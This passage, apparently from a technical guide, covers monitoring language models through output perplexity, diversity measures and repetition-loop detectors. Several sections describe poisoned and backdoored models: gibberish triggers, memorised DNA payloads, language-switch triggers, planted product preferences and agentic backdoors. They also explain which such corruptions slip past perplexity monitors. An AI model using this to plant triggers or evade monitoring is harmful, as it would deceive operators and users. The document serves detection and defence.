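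The poisoned model had memorised its payload, like the backdoored models that Wang and colleagues studied. In the gibberish attacks, every poisoned document contained different random text, so there was no single continuation to memorise, and the models could learn only to be unpredictable. Even without memorisation, an alarm for rising perplexity would be of little use on DNA, because DNA has only four bases. Guessing evenly among them gives a perplexity of 4, so healthy output at 3.1 to 3.4 is already near the top of the practical range. Completely random DNA would raise the score by less than 1 and never reach a cut-off of 50 or 100.

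A paired test can detect a consistent difference even in a small sample. Koilakos and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and tests whether they tend to go in one direction. For the 50 prompts that ended in a trigger, they report a p-value of 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all three Evo 2 triggers. This is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰, the smallest value the two-sided test can give with 50 pairs, and it occurs only if all the differences are in the same direction. The 15 prompts with the trigger alone also gave the smallest possible value for their sample size, 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. The three comparisons on ordinary DNA gave p-values between 0.52 and 0.84.

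In a second model, GENERator, one of the three triggers never worked. GENERator tokenizes DNA six bases at a time, and the last token of that trigger, ATATAT, was the third most common in the training data. It occurred about 31 million times, against roughly 27,000 poisoned examples, so its ordinary continuations far outnumbered the planted one. Perplexity did not change significantly on prompts ending in the trigger. A paired test can therefore show no change even when the training data was poisoned, if the poisoning failed, as it did with 100 documents in the text experiments.

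Comparing the output's probabilities with those from a clean copy of the model would expose the recitation more directly. For one of the GENERator triggers that worked, the poisoned model gave the first token of the payload a probability of 0.999, roughly 2,000 times the clean model's probability of about 0.0005. Later tokens can be less revealing, since even a clean model assigns a high probability to another A after a long run of them.

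An easier option for an operator without a clean copy is to remove the suspected trigger from the prompt and have the monitored model score the same continuation again. Poisoned models in all these experiments behaved normally without their triggers, so the model can serve as its own rough clean reference once the trigger is removed. Surprisal should be highest at the start of the payload, because a model that has memorised a passage may need only its opening words to predict the rest.

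### Corruption that stays fluent

Gibberish and recitation both move perplexity a long way. Many attackers would prefer output that reads normally, and several studies have planted such behaviour.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues further trained a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on poisoned text, so that it switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They describe the gibberish attack as a collapse of the model's distribution and the language switch as a targeted shift in it. They measured the switch by counting how often the language changed, not by perplexity, and the rate reached nearly 100%. Similar triggers can be tested publicly in *Gaperon*, a family of English-French models whose developers deliberately included harmless ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a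 nine-token Latin trigger that makes the 8-billion-parameter version switch from English to French, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives a success rate of up to 99% for the family's triggers.

Whether perplexity would reveal a language switch depends on the scorer. One trained mostly on English would give German a high perplexity whether or not anything was wrong with it. A multilingual scorer with the prompt in view would mainly assign a low probability to the first word after the switch, which would barely change the average over a long continuation. A simple language detector would be far more reliable, if the operator thinks to use one.

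Changed beliefs are harder to detect because they may not alter the style or language. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences in 50 product comparisons and false answers in 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison, used 40 in the poisoned data and kept 10 for testing. The attack had no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the topic. The poisoned chatbots consistently favoured the planted answers more often than clean ones did.

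Replacing "Epson" with "HP" would barely change average perplexity, so the researchers compared probabilities directly. They wrote two answers to each test question, one with the planted preference and one without, and checked which the model assigned a higher probability. They also ran the comparison on clean models, which sometimes assign the wrong answer a higher probability without any poisoning. The test is useful to an operator who already suspects a particular product or fact, but it doesn't help find the topic.

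The planted behaviour may also be an action. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger makes an AI agent run a malicious command, and such a command can be short, valid and readable.

### Answers that become less helpful

Output can also lose much of its content while remaining fluent. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added small restrictions to ordinary questions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", and uncorrupted models gave much shorter and less detailed answers. GPT-4o split the unrestricted answers into separate factual claims and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted answers.

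When the models answered freely first and then rewrote the answer to obey the ban, they kept much more of the original length, so the loss didn't come from an inability to write without commas. For 10 questions and two bans, the researchers scored all three versions conditioned on the question, using the base version of each model, from before its training as an assistant.

| Model | Length kept under the ban | Perplexity of free answer | Perplexity of answer under the ban | Perplexity of rewritten answer |
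|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Llama's and Mistral's answers lost about half their length, while their perplexity rose by only 0.7 and 0.3. Qwen's rose by 3.6, still far less than the rises of several hundred in the gibberish experiments. These rises also don't track how much content is missing, because removing commas makes any text a little unusual. Mistral's rewritten answers kept 91% of the original length but had a higher perplexity than the short ones, so a monitor that ranked the versions by perplexity would have rated the answers with less content as better.

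Paired outputs are still useful here if an AI judge rates their quality. When a judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, the restricted answers scored an average of 3.5% lower in quality than the free ones. When the same judge compared the two side by side, the restricted answers scored 23.4% lower in comprehensiveness. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the separate ratings combined four qualities, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a short answer can seem good until it is compared with a fuller one. An operator who already has paired continuations for the perplexity check can give the same pairs to a judge, though this requires running one more model.

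### Triggers that nobody has tried

The main limit of conditioned continuations is that they show only how the model behaves in contexts someone has tried. The researchers in these studies knew their triggers because they had planted them. An operator normally doesn't know the trigger and can't find it by brute force. The Latin trigger in *Gaperon* is nine tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁴² strings of that length.

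More varied prompts help when the corruption affects a whole topic. They help much less when the trigger is an exact string, although some backdoors also respond to near misses. In the DNA models, Koilakos and colleagues found that triggers with one changed base still set off the payload in 26% to 86% of prompts, depending on the model and trigger, and triggers with two changed bases did so in 0% to 49%. Backdoors in text can be more exact. In one poisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues tested, the true trigger led to harmful answers 96% of the time, and similar phrases only 7%. Near misses are useful only if the operator's prompts are already quite close to the trigger.

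Some methods search for triggers instead of guessing them. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to make a model reproduce its memorised poisoned examples, then looks for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Models don't always reproduce memorised material so readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) took 512 unprompted samples from a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

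*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another approach, which searches the model's weights for traces of the trigger without running the model. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It was less successful when the attacker's training penalised the pattern that the method uses. The trigger can also be longer than one token, so the operator may still have to work out the rest.

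Candidate strings from any of these searches can be tested with the four-batch design. The operator adds each candidate to the same prompts and compares the results with those for harmless strings of similar length and rarity, so that the model's ordinary reaction to strange input isn't mistaken for a backdoor. Live traffic may also contain triggers that no test set includes. By scoring a sample of real continuations and rerunning the unusual ones on a clean copy of the model, an operator can detect a gibberish trigger, but only after an attacker has started using it.

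## Unconditioned samples: scoring text generated from no prompt

Samples drawn without a prompt show what a model writes by default, and a large set of them can reveal a loss of variety. Much of the evidence on how perplexity behaves on such samples comes from research on diffusion language models, where scoring unprompted text became the standard test.

### Drawing and scoring the samples

The operator gives the model a start token, has it generate text to a fixed length, and repeats this with different random seeds until there are enough samples. Franca and Tong compared models using a bank of 1,024 samples from each. They kept every bank unchanged and calculated all their measures from the same texts. A monitor should do this too, so that the operator can read the texts that produced a strange score.

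The scorer can assign a probability to the first token only if a start token precedes it. Otherwise the average begins with the second token. The choice barely matters in a 1,024-token sample, but the first token carries 5% of the weight in a 20-token average, so the operator should treat it the same way in every sample.

The interpretation of unconditioned samples depends on how the model was trained. Developers typically train a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, on documents joined end to end with a marker between them, and the same marker serves as the start token. Text generated from that token imitates a random document from the training data, and a large bank of samples approximates the mix of subjects and formats in that data. Abrupt changes of subject can be normal in fixed-length samples. One piece of real text in Franca and Tong's reference bank goes from a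 family's evening before a football game to an article about red lightning, because one document ended and another began.

A chat-tuned model is harder to sample without a prompt. Its later training put a user's message before nearly every reply, so a bare start token is an unfamiliar context. The model may revert to document-like text or write both sides of a conversation. The neutral instruction that Davydov and colleagues used avoids this problem, but the samples then show the model's default answer to one short prompt instead of its imitation of the training data. Those answers may be very similar even in a healthy model, so low variety is a warning sign only if the clean reference was more varied.

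### An early use: finding memorised text

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used unprompted samples for a different purpose, to find passages that GPT-2 had memorised. The researchers drew 200,000 samples of 256 tokens from the largest version of the model, using a start token and top-k sampling with k = 40. They then used GPT-2 to score the samples and examined those with the lowest perplexity.

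"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" reports that GPT-2's unprompted samples included the full text of the MIT software licence and several hundred copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. They also included many repetition loops, such as "I love you" over and over, which GPT-2 had not memorised. Of 100 samples inspected from the 1,000 with the lowest perplexity, only 9 contained memorised text.

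Ranking samples by the logarithm of their perplexity divided by their size after compression with zlib, an ordinary file compressor, worked much better. A loop has low perplexity and compresses very well, while a memorised licence has low perplexity but compresses less well. With this ranking, 59 of the 100 inspected samples contained memorised text. Ranking by the lowest perplexity in any 50-token window found 33 such samples, because it could pick out a memorised passage inside an otherwise ordinary sample. A monitor can use the first method to separate loops from memorised text and the second to find a short stretch of unusually predictable text.

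Language models normally recite some of their training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported memorisation rates of 0.135% for the largest GPT-2 and 0.294% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. An operator who finds a recited licence should therefore check how often the clean reference model recites text before suspecting the training data.

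### Why diffusion researchers adopted the measure

A diffusion language model starts with blanks or random noise and revises many positions at each step, so it could in principle finish in fewer steps than the text has tokens. Researchers need a way to measure how much using fewer steps lowers the quality of the text.

Researchers can calculate only an upper bound on held-out perplexity for most of these models. According to Kornhardt and colleagues, that bound is tight for models that corrupt text by masking tokens and looser for models that swap in random tokens. A lower figure may therefore reflect a tighter bound rather than a better model. Researchers also can't use the bound to compare two samplers for the same discrete diffusion model. Output perplexity requires only samples, so they can calculate it for every model and sampler.

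Researchers knew that repetitive text could get a low perplexity, so many began to report *unigram entropy* as well. This is the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, averaged over all the texts. The entropy is 0 for a text that repeats a single token, and ln 400, or 5.99 nats, for a text that uses 400 different tokens equally often. They hoped that a low perplexity together with a normal entropy would indicate good text.

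### Four samplers with no model behind them

Franca and Tong tested this pair of scores with four simple programs that use only counts of common tokens and phrases from a text collection, without a neural network or training.

- Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common tokens, according to their frequencies. The result has common words but no grammar.
- Mirror-k fills the first half of the text in the same way, then copies it into the second half.
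- Periodic-k lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is full. Every sample is identical.
- Phrase bank-m strings together five-token phrases, drawn at random from the m most common ones. Each phrase is real text, but it has no connection to the next.

The table compares them with several trained models and with real text from OpenWebText. Self-BLEU measures how much the samples overlap with each other, and is 1 if they are identical. MAUVE measures how closely a collection matches real text, and is 1 for a perfect match.

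| Source | Output perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real OpenWebText | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
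| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 IID | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", and continues through the list of common tokens. Yet its perplexity is close to that of real text and better than every trained model's in the comparison except CoBit-M's. Its unigram entropy is higher than that of real text.

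The low score comes from the repeats. In a 1,024-token sample, the first 400 tokens are new and the other 624 repeat them. If the repeats add almost no loss, the first 400 tokens must have a perplexity of about 2,000 for the whole text to score 19.6. Similarly, the first half of Mirror-5000 would have a perplexity of about 1,700 alone, but the second half adds almost no loss and lowers the overall perplexity to 40.8.

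The result holds for more than one choice of k. Franca and Tong tried many list lengths, and the Periodic samplers whose entropy fell within the range of the trained models had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14. On LM1B, a collection of shorter texts, Periodic-64 had a perplexity of 29.4, lower than real text (56.9) and every trained diffusion model.

All four samplers did very poorly on other measures. None had a MAUVE score above 0.010. Four language models also judged pairs of texts, and three ranked all four samplers below every trained model. The fourth judge, MiniMax-M3, did not pick a winner in 93% of its comparisons.

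A corrupted model is unlikely to fail exactly as Periodic-400 does, and a reader would notice that failure within one line. CoBit-M is closer to a failure that a monitor might need to detect. It had the lowest output perplexity of the 12 trained models and a normal unigram entropy. But its Self-BLEU was about eleven times that of real text, and it came last on average across six measures of how well the models' samples matched real text. Running it for more steps lowered its perplexity further while its samples became more alike.

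Nemotron, the most decisive of the four judges, ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models. It compared only two texts at a time, so it couldn't account for similarities across the whole bank. Ranking the trained models by output perplexity gave nearly the same order as Nemotron's, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This suggests that perplexity tracked fluency when nobody was trying to exploit it, but CoBit-M's problem was not a lack of fluency.

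### Copies, templates and mixtures

Kornhardt and colleagues began their copying experiment with 3,000 real passages of 1,024 tokens. As copies of one passage replaced the others, output perplexity fell from 14.1 to 8.9, while unigram entropy stayed within 0.001 of 5.437.

The improvement depended on which passage they copied, and one that was harder to predict would have raised the perplexity. Jiang and colleagues repeated groups of ordinary passages instead of a single one. Perplexity was 25.96 for a control set of 512 different passages and 25.69 for a set of 64 passages repeated eight times each, so removing seven-eighths of the distinct texts barely changed it.

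An operator who has token probabilities from both the monitored model and a clean copy can detect a complete collapse from their log-ratio, without any new measure. Suppose the monitored model always writes one text, and the clean copy gives that text a perplexity of 8.9. The monitored model gives each token a probability of 1, so the average log-ratio rises from 0 to ln 8.9, or 2.19 nats per token. The measures below are more useful when only the text is available.

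A collapsed model can produce texts that are nearly identical without being exact copies. Jiang and colleagues made 512 versions of one news article by changing only names and numbers. All 512 were distinct, so a search for exact duplicates would have found nothing, but they had the same token in 986 of their 1,024 positions. They resemble the output of a model that reuses one template and changes only the details. The versions also had identical unigram entropies, because substituting one name for another doesn't change how often tokens repeat within a text.

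In another test, Jiang and colleagues combined two kinds of bad text. Of 512 samples, 205 repeated a passage, and the other 307 joined fragments from unrelated sources. One of these, for example, started as a football guide and turned into instructions for editing images.

| Collection | Output perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passages (205) | 4.14 | 5.118 |
| Joined fragments (307) | 22.16 | 5.650 |
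| All 512 together | 11.32 | 5.437 |
| Real text | 15.14 | 5.443 |

The repeated passages had too little entropy and the joined fragments too much, so the average entropy was almost exactly normal. Perplexity still fell by a quarter, but only because of the proportions of the two types; with about 23% repeated passages and 77% joined fragments, the pooled perplexity would have matched that of real text. A histogram of the individual scores would probably have shown two separate groups, one far below the normal average and one above it.

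Drawing more samples doesn't solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues prove that for any collection of equally long texts, some weighted selection of at most three of them has exactly the same output perplexity and average unigram entropy as the whole collection. As in the earlier proof about generators with two outputs, each text is a point on a plane. Here the collection's average can lie anywhere inside the cloud of points, so matching it can take three texts instead of two.

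### How a rounding error lowered perplexity

The software that draws the tokens can also reduce variety. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, investigated why masked diffusion models appeared to overtake ordinary ones in output perplexity when they ran for enough steps. At about 50,000 steps, one such model reached a perplexity below 15, but its text could be little more than the word "lane" repeated.

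The cause was a common method of random sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the software draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise, $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$. It then picks the token with the largest value of $\ln \pi_i + g_i$. With exact arithmetic, this selects each token with probability $\pi_i$. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the largest number below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, so the noise cannot exceed about 16.6. Unlikely tokens need very large noise to win, so this limit makes the software pick them less often than it should.

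Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem when a model fills in one token at a time, as ordinary language models do. The usual sampler for a masked diffusion model chooses at every step whether to fill each blank position or leave it blank. This choice is far more lopsided, because with thousands of steps the sampler leaves a given position blank at nearly every one.

Suppose the model runs for 2,048 steps and, on an early step, one token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that fills a position. Its probability on that step is about 1 in 20 million. The noise limit reduces that probability by about 70%, according to the formula Zheng and colleagues derive. A token with a 1 in 100 chance of filling the position loses only about 1% of its probability. Rare tokens therefore disappear first, much as they would at a lower temperature. The error also affects which positions the sampler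 fills first, which reduces variety further.

To confirm the cause, Zheng and colleagues changed only the sampling code and generated eight texts with each version.

| Sampling arithmetic | Output perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit imposed | 28.64 | 5.12 |

With the error corrected, the masked diffusion models had perplexities of around 100, while an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data stayed below 40, so the diffusion models had never been ahead. A monitor that looked only for rising perplexity would have missed the error and flagged the correction, because the error had lowered perplexity to about a quarter of its correct value.

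Published scores for a single model still vary in a similar pattern. For MDLM at about 1,000 steps, Franca and Tong report a perplexity of 110.5 with an entropy of 5.64, Kornhardt and colleagues report 59.4 with 5.45, and Jiang and colleagues report 42.25 with 5.28. Perplexity and entropy fall together, as they would if some samplers allowed less variety than others. Numerical precision is one possible reason, though the three benchmarks may have differed in other settings too.

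### Measures of variety across samples

Some measures of variety compare samples with each other, and others compare them with a reference collection. Most of these studies use human text as the collection, but a monitor should use a bank of samples from the clean reference.

*Entropy at each position* is the simplest to calculate. The software computes the entropy of the first tokens across all samples, does the same for each later position, and averages the results. If all the samples are identical, the average is 0. For the news template with 512 versions, the average can't exceed 0.23 nats, because only 38 positions vary and none of those can exceed ln 512, or 6.24 nats. The result depends on the number of samples, so the clean and suspect banks must be the same size.

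This measure can overstate the variety of text that merely shifts position. If Periodic-400 began each sample at a random point in its list, the entropy at each position would be close to 6 nats, even though the program could produce only 400 different texts. Mirror also appears varied, because the tokens at each position are as random as in independent draws, even though the second half of each sample copies the first. Franca and Tong tried dividing output perplexity by the exponential of this entropy, which removes the advantage of identical samples. But the adjustment uses twice Mirror's true entropy, and Mirror then scored better than every trained diffusion model.

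*Self-BLEU* measures the overlap in sequences of two to four tokens between pairs of samples, averaged over the pairs. It would detect the shifted copies that position-wise entropy misses, because sequences can match wherever they occur. It also detected CoBit-M, which scored 0.545 against 0.050 for real text. Mirror scored a normal 0.053 because its repetition is within each sample, not between samples. Self-BLEU would also tend to miss samples that make the same point in different words.

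*MAUVE* compares whole collections. A language model, usually GPT-2 Large, converts each text into a vector, and a clustering program groups the vectors from both collections together. The software then counts what share of each collection falls into each cluster, giving two histograms, $P$ for the reference and $Q$ for the generated text. Comparing them directly with KL divergence can give an infinite result when one collection has nothing in some cluster. *MAUVE* avoids this by comparing each histogram with a mixture of the two,

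$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$$

for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The divergence of $Q$ from the mixture reflects text that the model writes but the reference lacks, and the divergence of $P$ reflects text that the model fails to write. The two divergences trace a curve as $\lambda$ changes, and the area under it is the score.

Jiang and colleagues measured how several scores respond to collapse, using 1,024 texts in each collection. Their between-text entropy is the entropy of all tokens pooled, minus the average unigram entropy of the separate texts. Their own measure, the kernel distance, is near 0 when two collections match.

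| Collection | Output perplexity | Unigram entropy | Between-text entropy | MAUVE | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 14.91 | 5.436 | 2.078 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One text copied | 6.43 | 5.735 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| News template | 5.54 | 5.242 | 0.209 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Mixture of two faults | 11.37 | 5.441 | 2.087 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

Between-text entropy detects both kinds of collapse but does not detect the mixture, because the mixture's errors cancel in that measure too. MAUVE and the kernel distance respond to all three.

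MAUVE responds less to partial collapse. In the tests with 128-token passages, it fell from 0.960 for the control set to 0.887 when 256 passages appeared twice each, and to 0.057 when 64 passages appeared eight times each. MAUVE also missed some damage that perplexity detected. Replacing 13 tokens in the middle of every passage with tokens from another text raised perplexity from 26 to 44 but hardly changed MAUVE. Shuffling four blocks within each passage raised perplexity to about 50, while MAUVE stayed close to normal. But doubling the spaces between words cut MAUVE to 0.073, even though the meaning was intact. An operator should therefore use MAUVE to supplement perplexity.

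### How the representation affects the result

MAUVE is insensitive to some edits largely because it normally represents a text by GPT-2 Large's internal state at the last token, which depends only weakly on much earlier tokens. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced random tokens near the beginning of each text, and MAUVE did not detect the change. Averaging the states at all positions reduces this bias. But when the team inserted a meaningless marker token into the text, the averaged version's score was already close to zero at 10% insertion, so it could no longer distinguish moderate damage from severe.

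When comparing collections of text, the choice of encoder, the model that turns text into vectors, can matter more than the choice of distance formula. Franca and Tong combined five encoders with four distance formulas. For any one encoder, the formulas ranked the generators almost identically, with rank correlations averaging 0.97. Changing the encoder moved one diffusion model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth.

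MAUVE scores also depend on how many texts the operator compares. Every trained generator that Franca and Tong tested scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and one dropped from fourth place to eighth as the number grew. A monitor that compared the score of a small new set of texts with an old score from a larger set could miss a real decline.

Two newer measures keep more information about each text. Jiang and colleagues' kernel distance uses the states at all its tokens as well as the last one. A function called a kernel then gives each pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1. With real texts $X$ and $X'$ and generated texts $Y$ and $Y'$, the distance is

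$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)]$$

Copies make the second term equal to 1, which is why the distance for one copied text is so large. Kornhardt and colleagues' measure, SOL, also uses the states at every token. It projects them onto many random lines, where comparing two distributions requires little more than sorting numbers. SOL rose sharply in the copying experiment. The researchers recommend a newer encoder, Dream, because it reads text in both directions and gives similar weight to all positions. People judged how human-like eight generators were, and SOL's rank correlation with those judgements was at least 0.952 with Dream, compared with 0.881 with GPT-2 Large.

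Rare faults are still hard to detect with these measures. Jiang and colleagues show that if a share $\varepsilon$ of the output is corrupt and the rest matches the reference, the kernel distance is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and can't exceed $2\varepsilon^2$. If 1% of samples were gibberish, the distance would be at most 0.0002, less than a hundredth of the value for the mixture in the table. Computing each sample's perplexity would make the gibberish far easier to find.

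A compression-based measure avoids encoders. Franca and Tong fit one compressor to the reference text and another to the generated text, freeze both, and measure how many extra bits per byte each needs for new text from the other source. The extra bits the generated-text compressor needs for reference text show what the model fails to cover. The extra bits the reference-text compressor needs for generated text show what the model writes that the reference would not contain. For ELF-M these were 0.181 and 0.050 bits per byte, which suggests realistic but narrow output. The first figure was 5.94 for Periodic-400 and at most 0.48 for every trained model.

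The compressor predicts each bit from at most the previous 20 bits, or two and a half characters of plain English. It can detect unusual spelling, formatting and short word patterns, but not whether one sentence follows from another. A model that joined ordinary sentences from unrelated documents could therefore pass this test.

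## Repetition loops, which lower perplexity

A language model that has started to repeat itself tends to continue, because each copy it writes makes the next one more probable. Perplexity therefore falls as the loop goes on.

### Why repetition feeds itself

Once a model has written the same sentence twice, a third copy is more probable than the second was. The model's training data includes refrains, lists and tables, where text that has repeated once often repeats again, so the model has learned to copy. Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. The third copy adds another example of the same continuation, which makes a fourth more probable still.

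In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" in the context raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured the effect by feeding models a sentence repeated 100 times and tracking the average probability of its tokens. Repetition raises this probability less for sentences that start out improbable, such as strings of random tokens.

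*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended this to eleven open models and up to 200 copies of the repeated text. Most of the rise in token probability came within the first few copies. After 200 copies, the chance of any token other than the repeated one was typically about 1 in 400 in the model with the weakest effect and about 1 in 66 million in the model with the strongest.

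A model in a repetition loop completes another copy of a sentence only if it samples the expected token at every position, so the chance of a full copy is the product of the token probabilities. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, that chance is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, and the model writes about 4.5 more copies on average before it deviates. At 0.999 per token, the average is about 50.

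Sampling settings can make it impossible for the model to leave a loop. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, if a token has a probability of at least 0.9, the software keeps only that token. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. With this setting, between 71% and 100% of their test passages, depending on the model, stayed locked at every position through the last ten copies. Without truncation, no position is locked, but a loop can still continue to the length limit. At a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and JSON, compared with 59 under its recommended settings.

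### Low perplexity in early measurements

Holtzman and colleagues published the best-known figures on this in the 2020 conference version of their paper. They had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens with various sampling methods and used the same model to score the results. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

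| Source of text | Perplexity | Share ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once (16 here) and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Both produced text with far lower perplexity under GPT-2 than human writing, and much of it was repetitive.

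Perplexity doesn't measure how much a text repeats, however. Greedy decoding and beam search produced text with almost the same perplexity, but the greedy text ended in repetition two and a half times as often. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the apparent drop in repetition with wider beams largely to shorter texts, which have less room for a loop. Text that is bland but not repetitive can also have low perplexity.

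### How a loop hides in an average

Take a text of 1,000 tokens. The first 200 are ordinary, with a perplexity of 20, and the other 800 are one 20-token sentence written 40 times, with each token given a probability of 0.99. (The first copy would really be less predictable, but that hardly matters here.) The total negative log-probability is

$$200 \ln 20 + 800\,(-\ln 0.99) = 599.1 + 8.0 = 607.2 \text{ nats}$$

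which is 0.607 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 1.8. Four-fifths of the text is useless, yet an alarm set to fire above 50 or 100 would pass it.

A short loop lowers the overall perplexity much less. If only the last 60 tokens repeat, it falls from 20 to 16.7, which could easily be normal variation. The lowest perplexity in any 50-token window would still be about 1.01, so the operator should record that as well.

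The choice of scorer matters less for loops than for most other failures, because almost any language model can predict a sentence that has just appeared 20 times. The exception is a loop longer than the scorer's context. GPT-2's context holds only 1,024 tokens, so it would score each repeat of a 1,500-token passage as if it were new text.

Comparing the monitored model with a clean copy does little to detect loops, because the clean copy usually gives the repeated tokens high probability too. If the monitored model gives a repeated token a probability of 0.99 and the clean copy gives it 0.98, the log-ratio is only 0.01 nats. Any large differences will be at the few tokens where the loop began.

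### What other measures detect

Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) came across this failure while studying memorisation in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*. They had the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model continue 800 prompts from Wikipedia articles on technical subjects, then looked for runs of tokens that each had a probability of at least 0.9. They divided the runs into six-token windows and searched for each window in the training data. Some of the output degenerated into loops, and its perplexity was surprisingly low even when scored without the preceding text. They concluded that perplexity alone is not enough to detect degeneration and called for complementary measures.

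Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, propose one. At each position in a text, the scorer assigns a log-probability to every token in its vocabulary, and this list of numbers can be treated as a point in space. Let $S(\varepsilon)$ be the share of all pairs of points that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. For small distances,

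$$S(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{d}$$

and $d$ is the correlation dimension. For points spread along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of close pairs, so $d$ is 1. On a flat surface it quadruples them, so $d$ is 2. A loop keeps returning to nearly the same points, which gives a low dimension. Encyclopedia articles on philosophy averaged about 6.5, and obviously repetitive text came out below 2.

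Du and Tanaka-Ishii used GPT-4o to build a set of normal and deliberately bad answers to twenty general questions, then scored the answers with Falcon3-10B to compare the measure with perplexity.

| Answers | Perplexity | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.79 | 5.04 |
| Repetitive | 1.25 | 3.80 |
| Incoherent | 13.24 | 3.96 |
| Bland | 4.24 | 4.51 |

Du and Tanaka-Ishii also summarise which methods detect which faults. In their summary, perplexity does not detect repetition. Counts of repeated phrases detect repetition but not incoherent or bland text, MAUVE detects incoherence but not repetition, and only correlation dimension detects all three. Their rating of perplexity seems too harsh, because the repetitive answers had by far the largest change in perplexity and setting a minimum would have caught them. Their stronger objection is that perplexity rises for some faults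 and falls for others. An operator can deal with that by setting both a minimum and a maximum, although the gap between 10.79 and 13.24 is small enough to miss.

Correlation dimension can also be either too low or too high in degenerate or corrupt text. The incoherent answers scored below normal, but text with randomly shuffled words typically scores above 10. Calculating it also requires the full list of probabilities at every position, which commercial interfaces generally don't provide.

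### Practical detectors

**A lower limit on perplexity** is the easiest check to add. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) labelled a sample as repetition if its average negative log-probability was below 1 (a perplexity below about 2.7, using natural logarithms). This worked better than counting repeated phrases, because a loop can change slightly from one copy to the next. The 1,000-token example, with an average negative log-probability of 0.607, would fall below the limit, but many healthy answers from current models would too. For example, the unrestricted answers in the comma-ban experiment had average perplexities of 1.8 to 2.0 when scored with the question included as context.

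**The share of repeated four-grams** needs only the text. A four-gram is a sequence of four consecutive tokens, and the usual formula is

$$\text{rep-4} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct four-grams}}{\text{all four-grams}}$$

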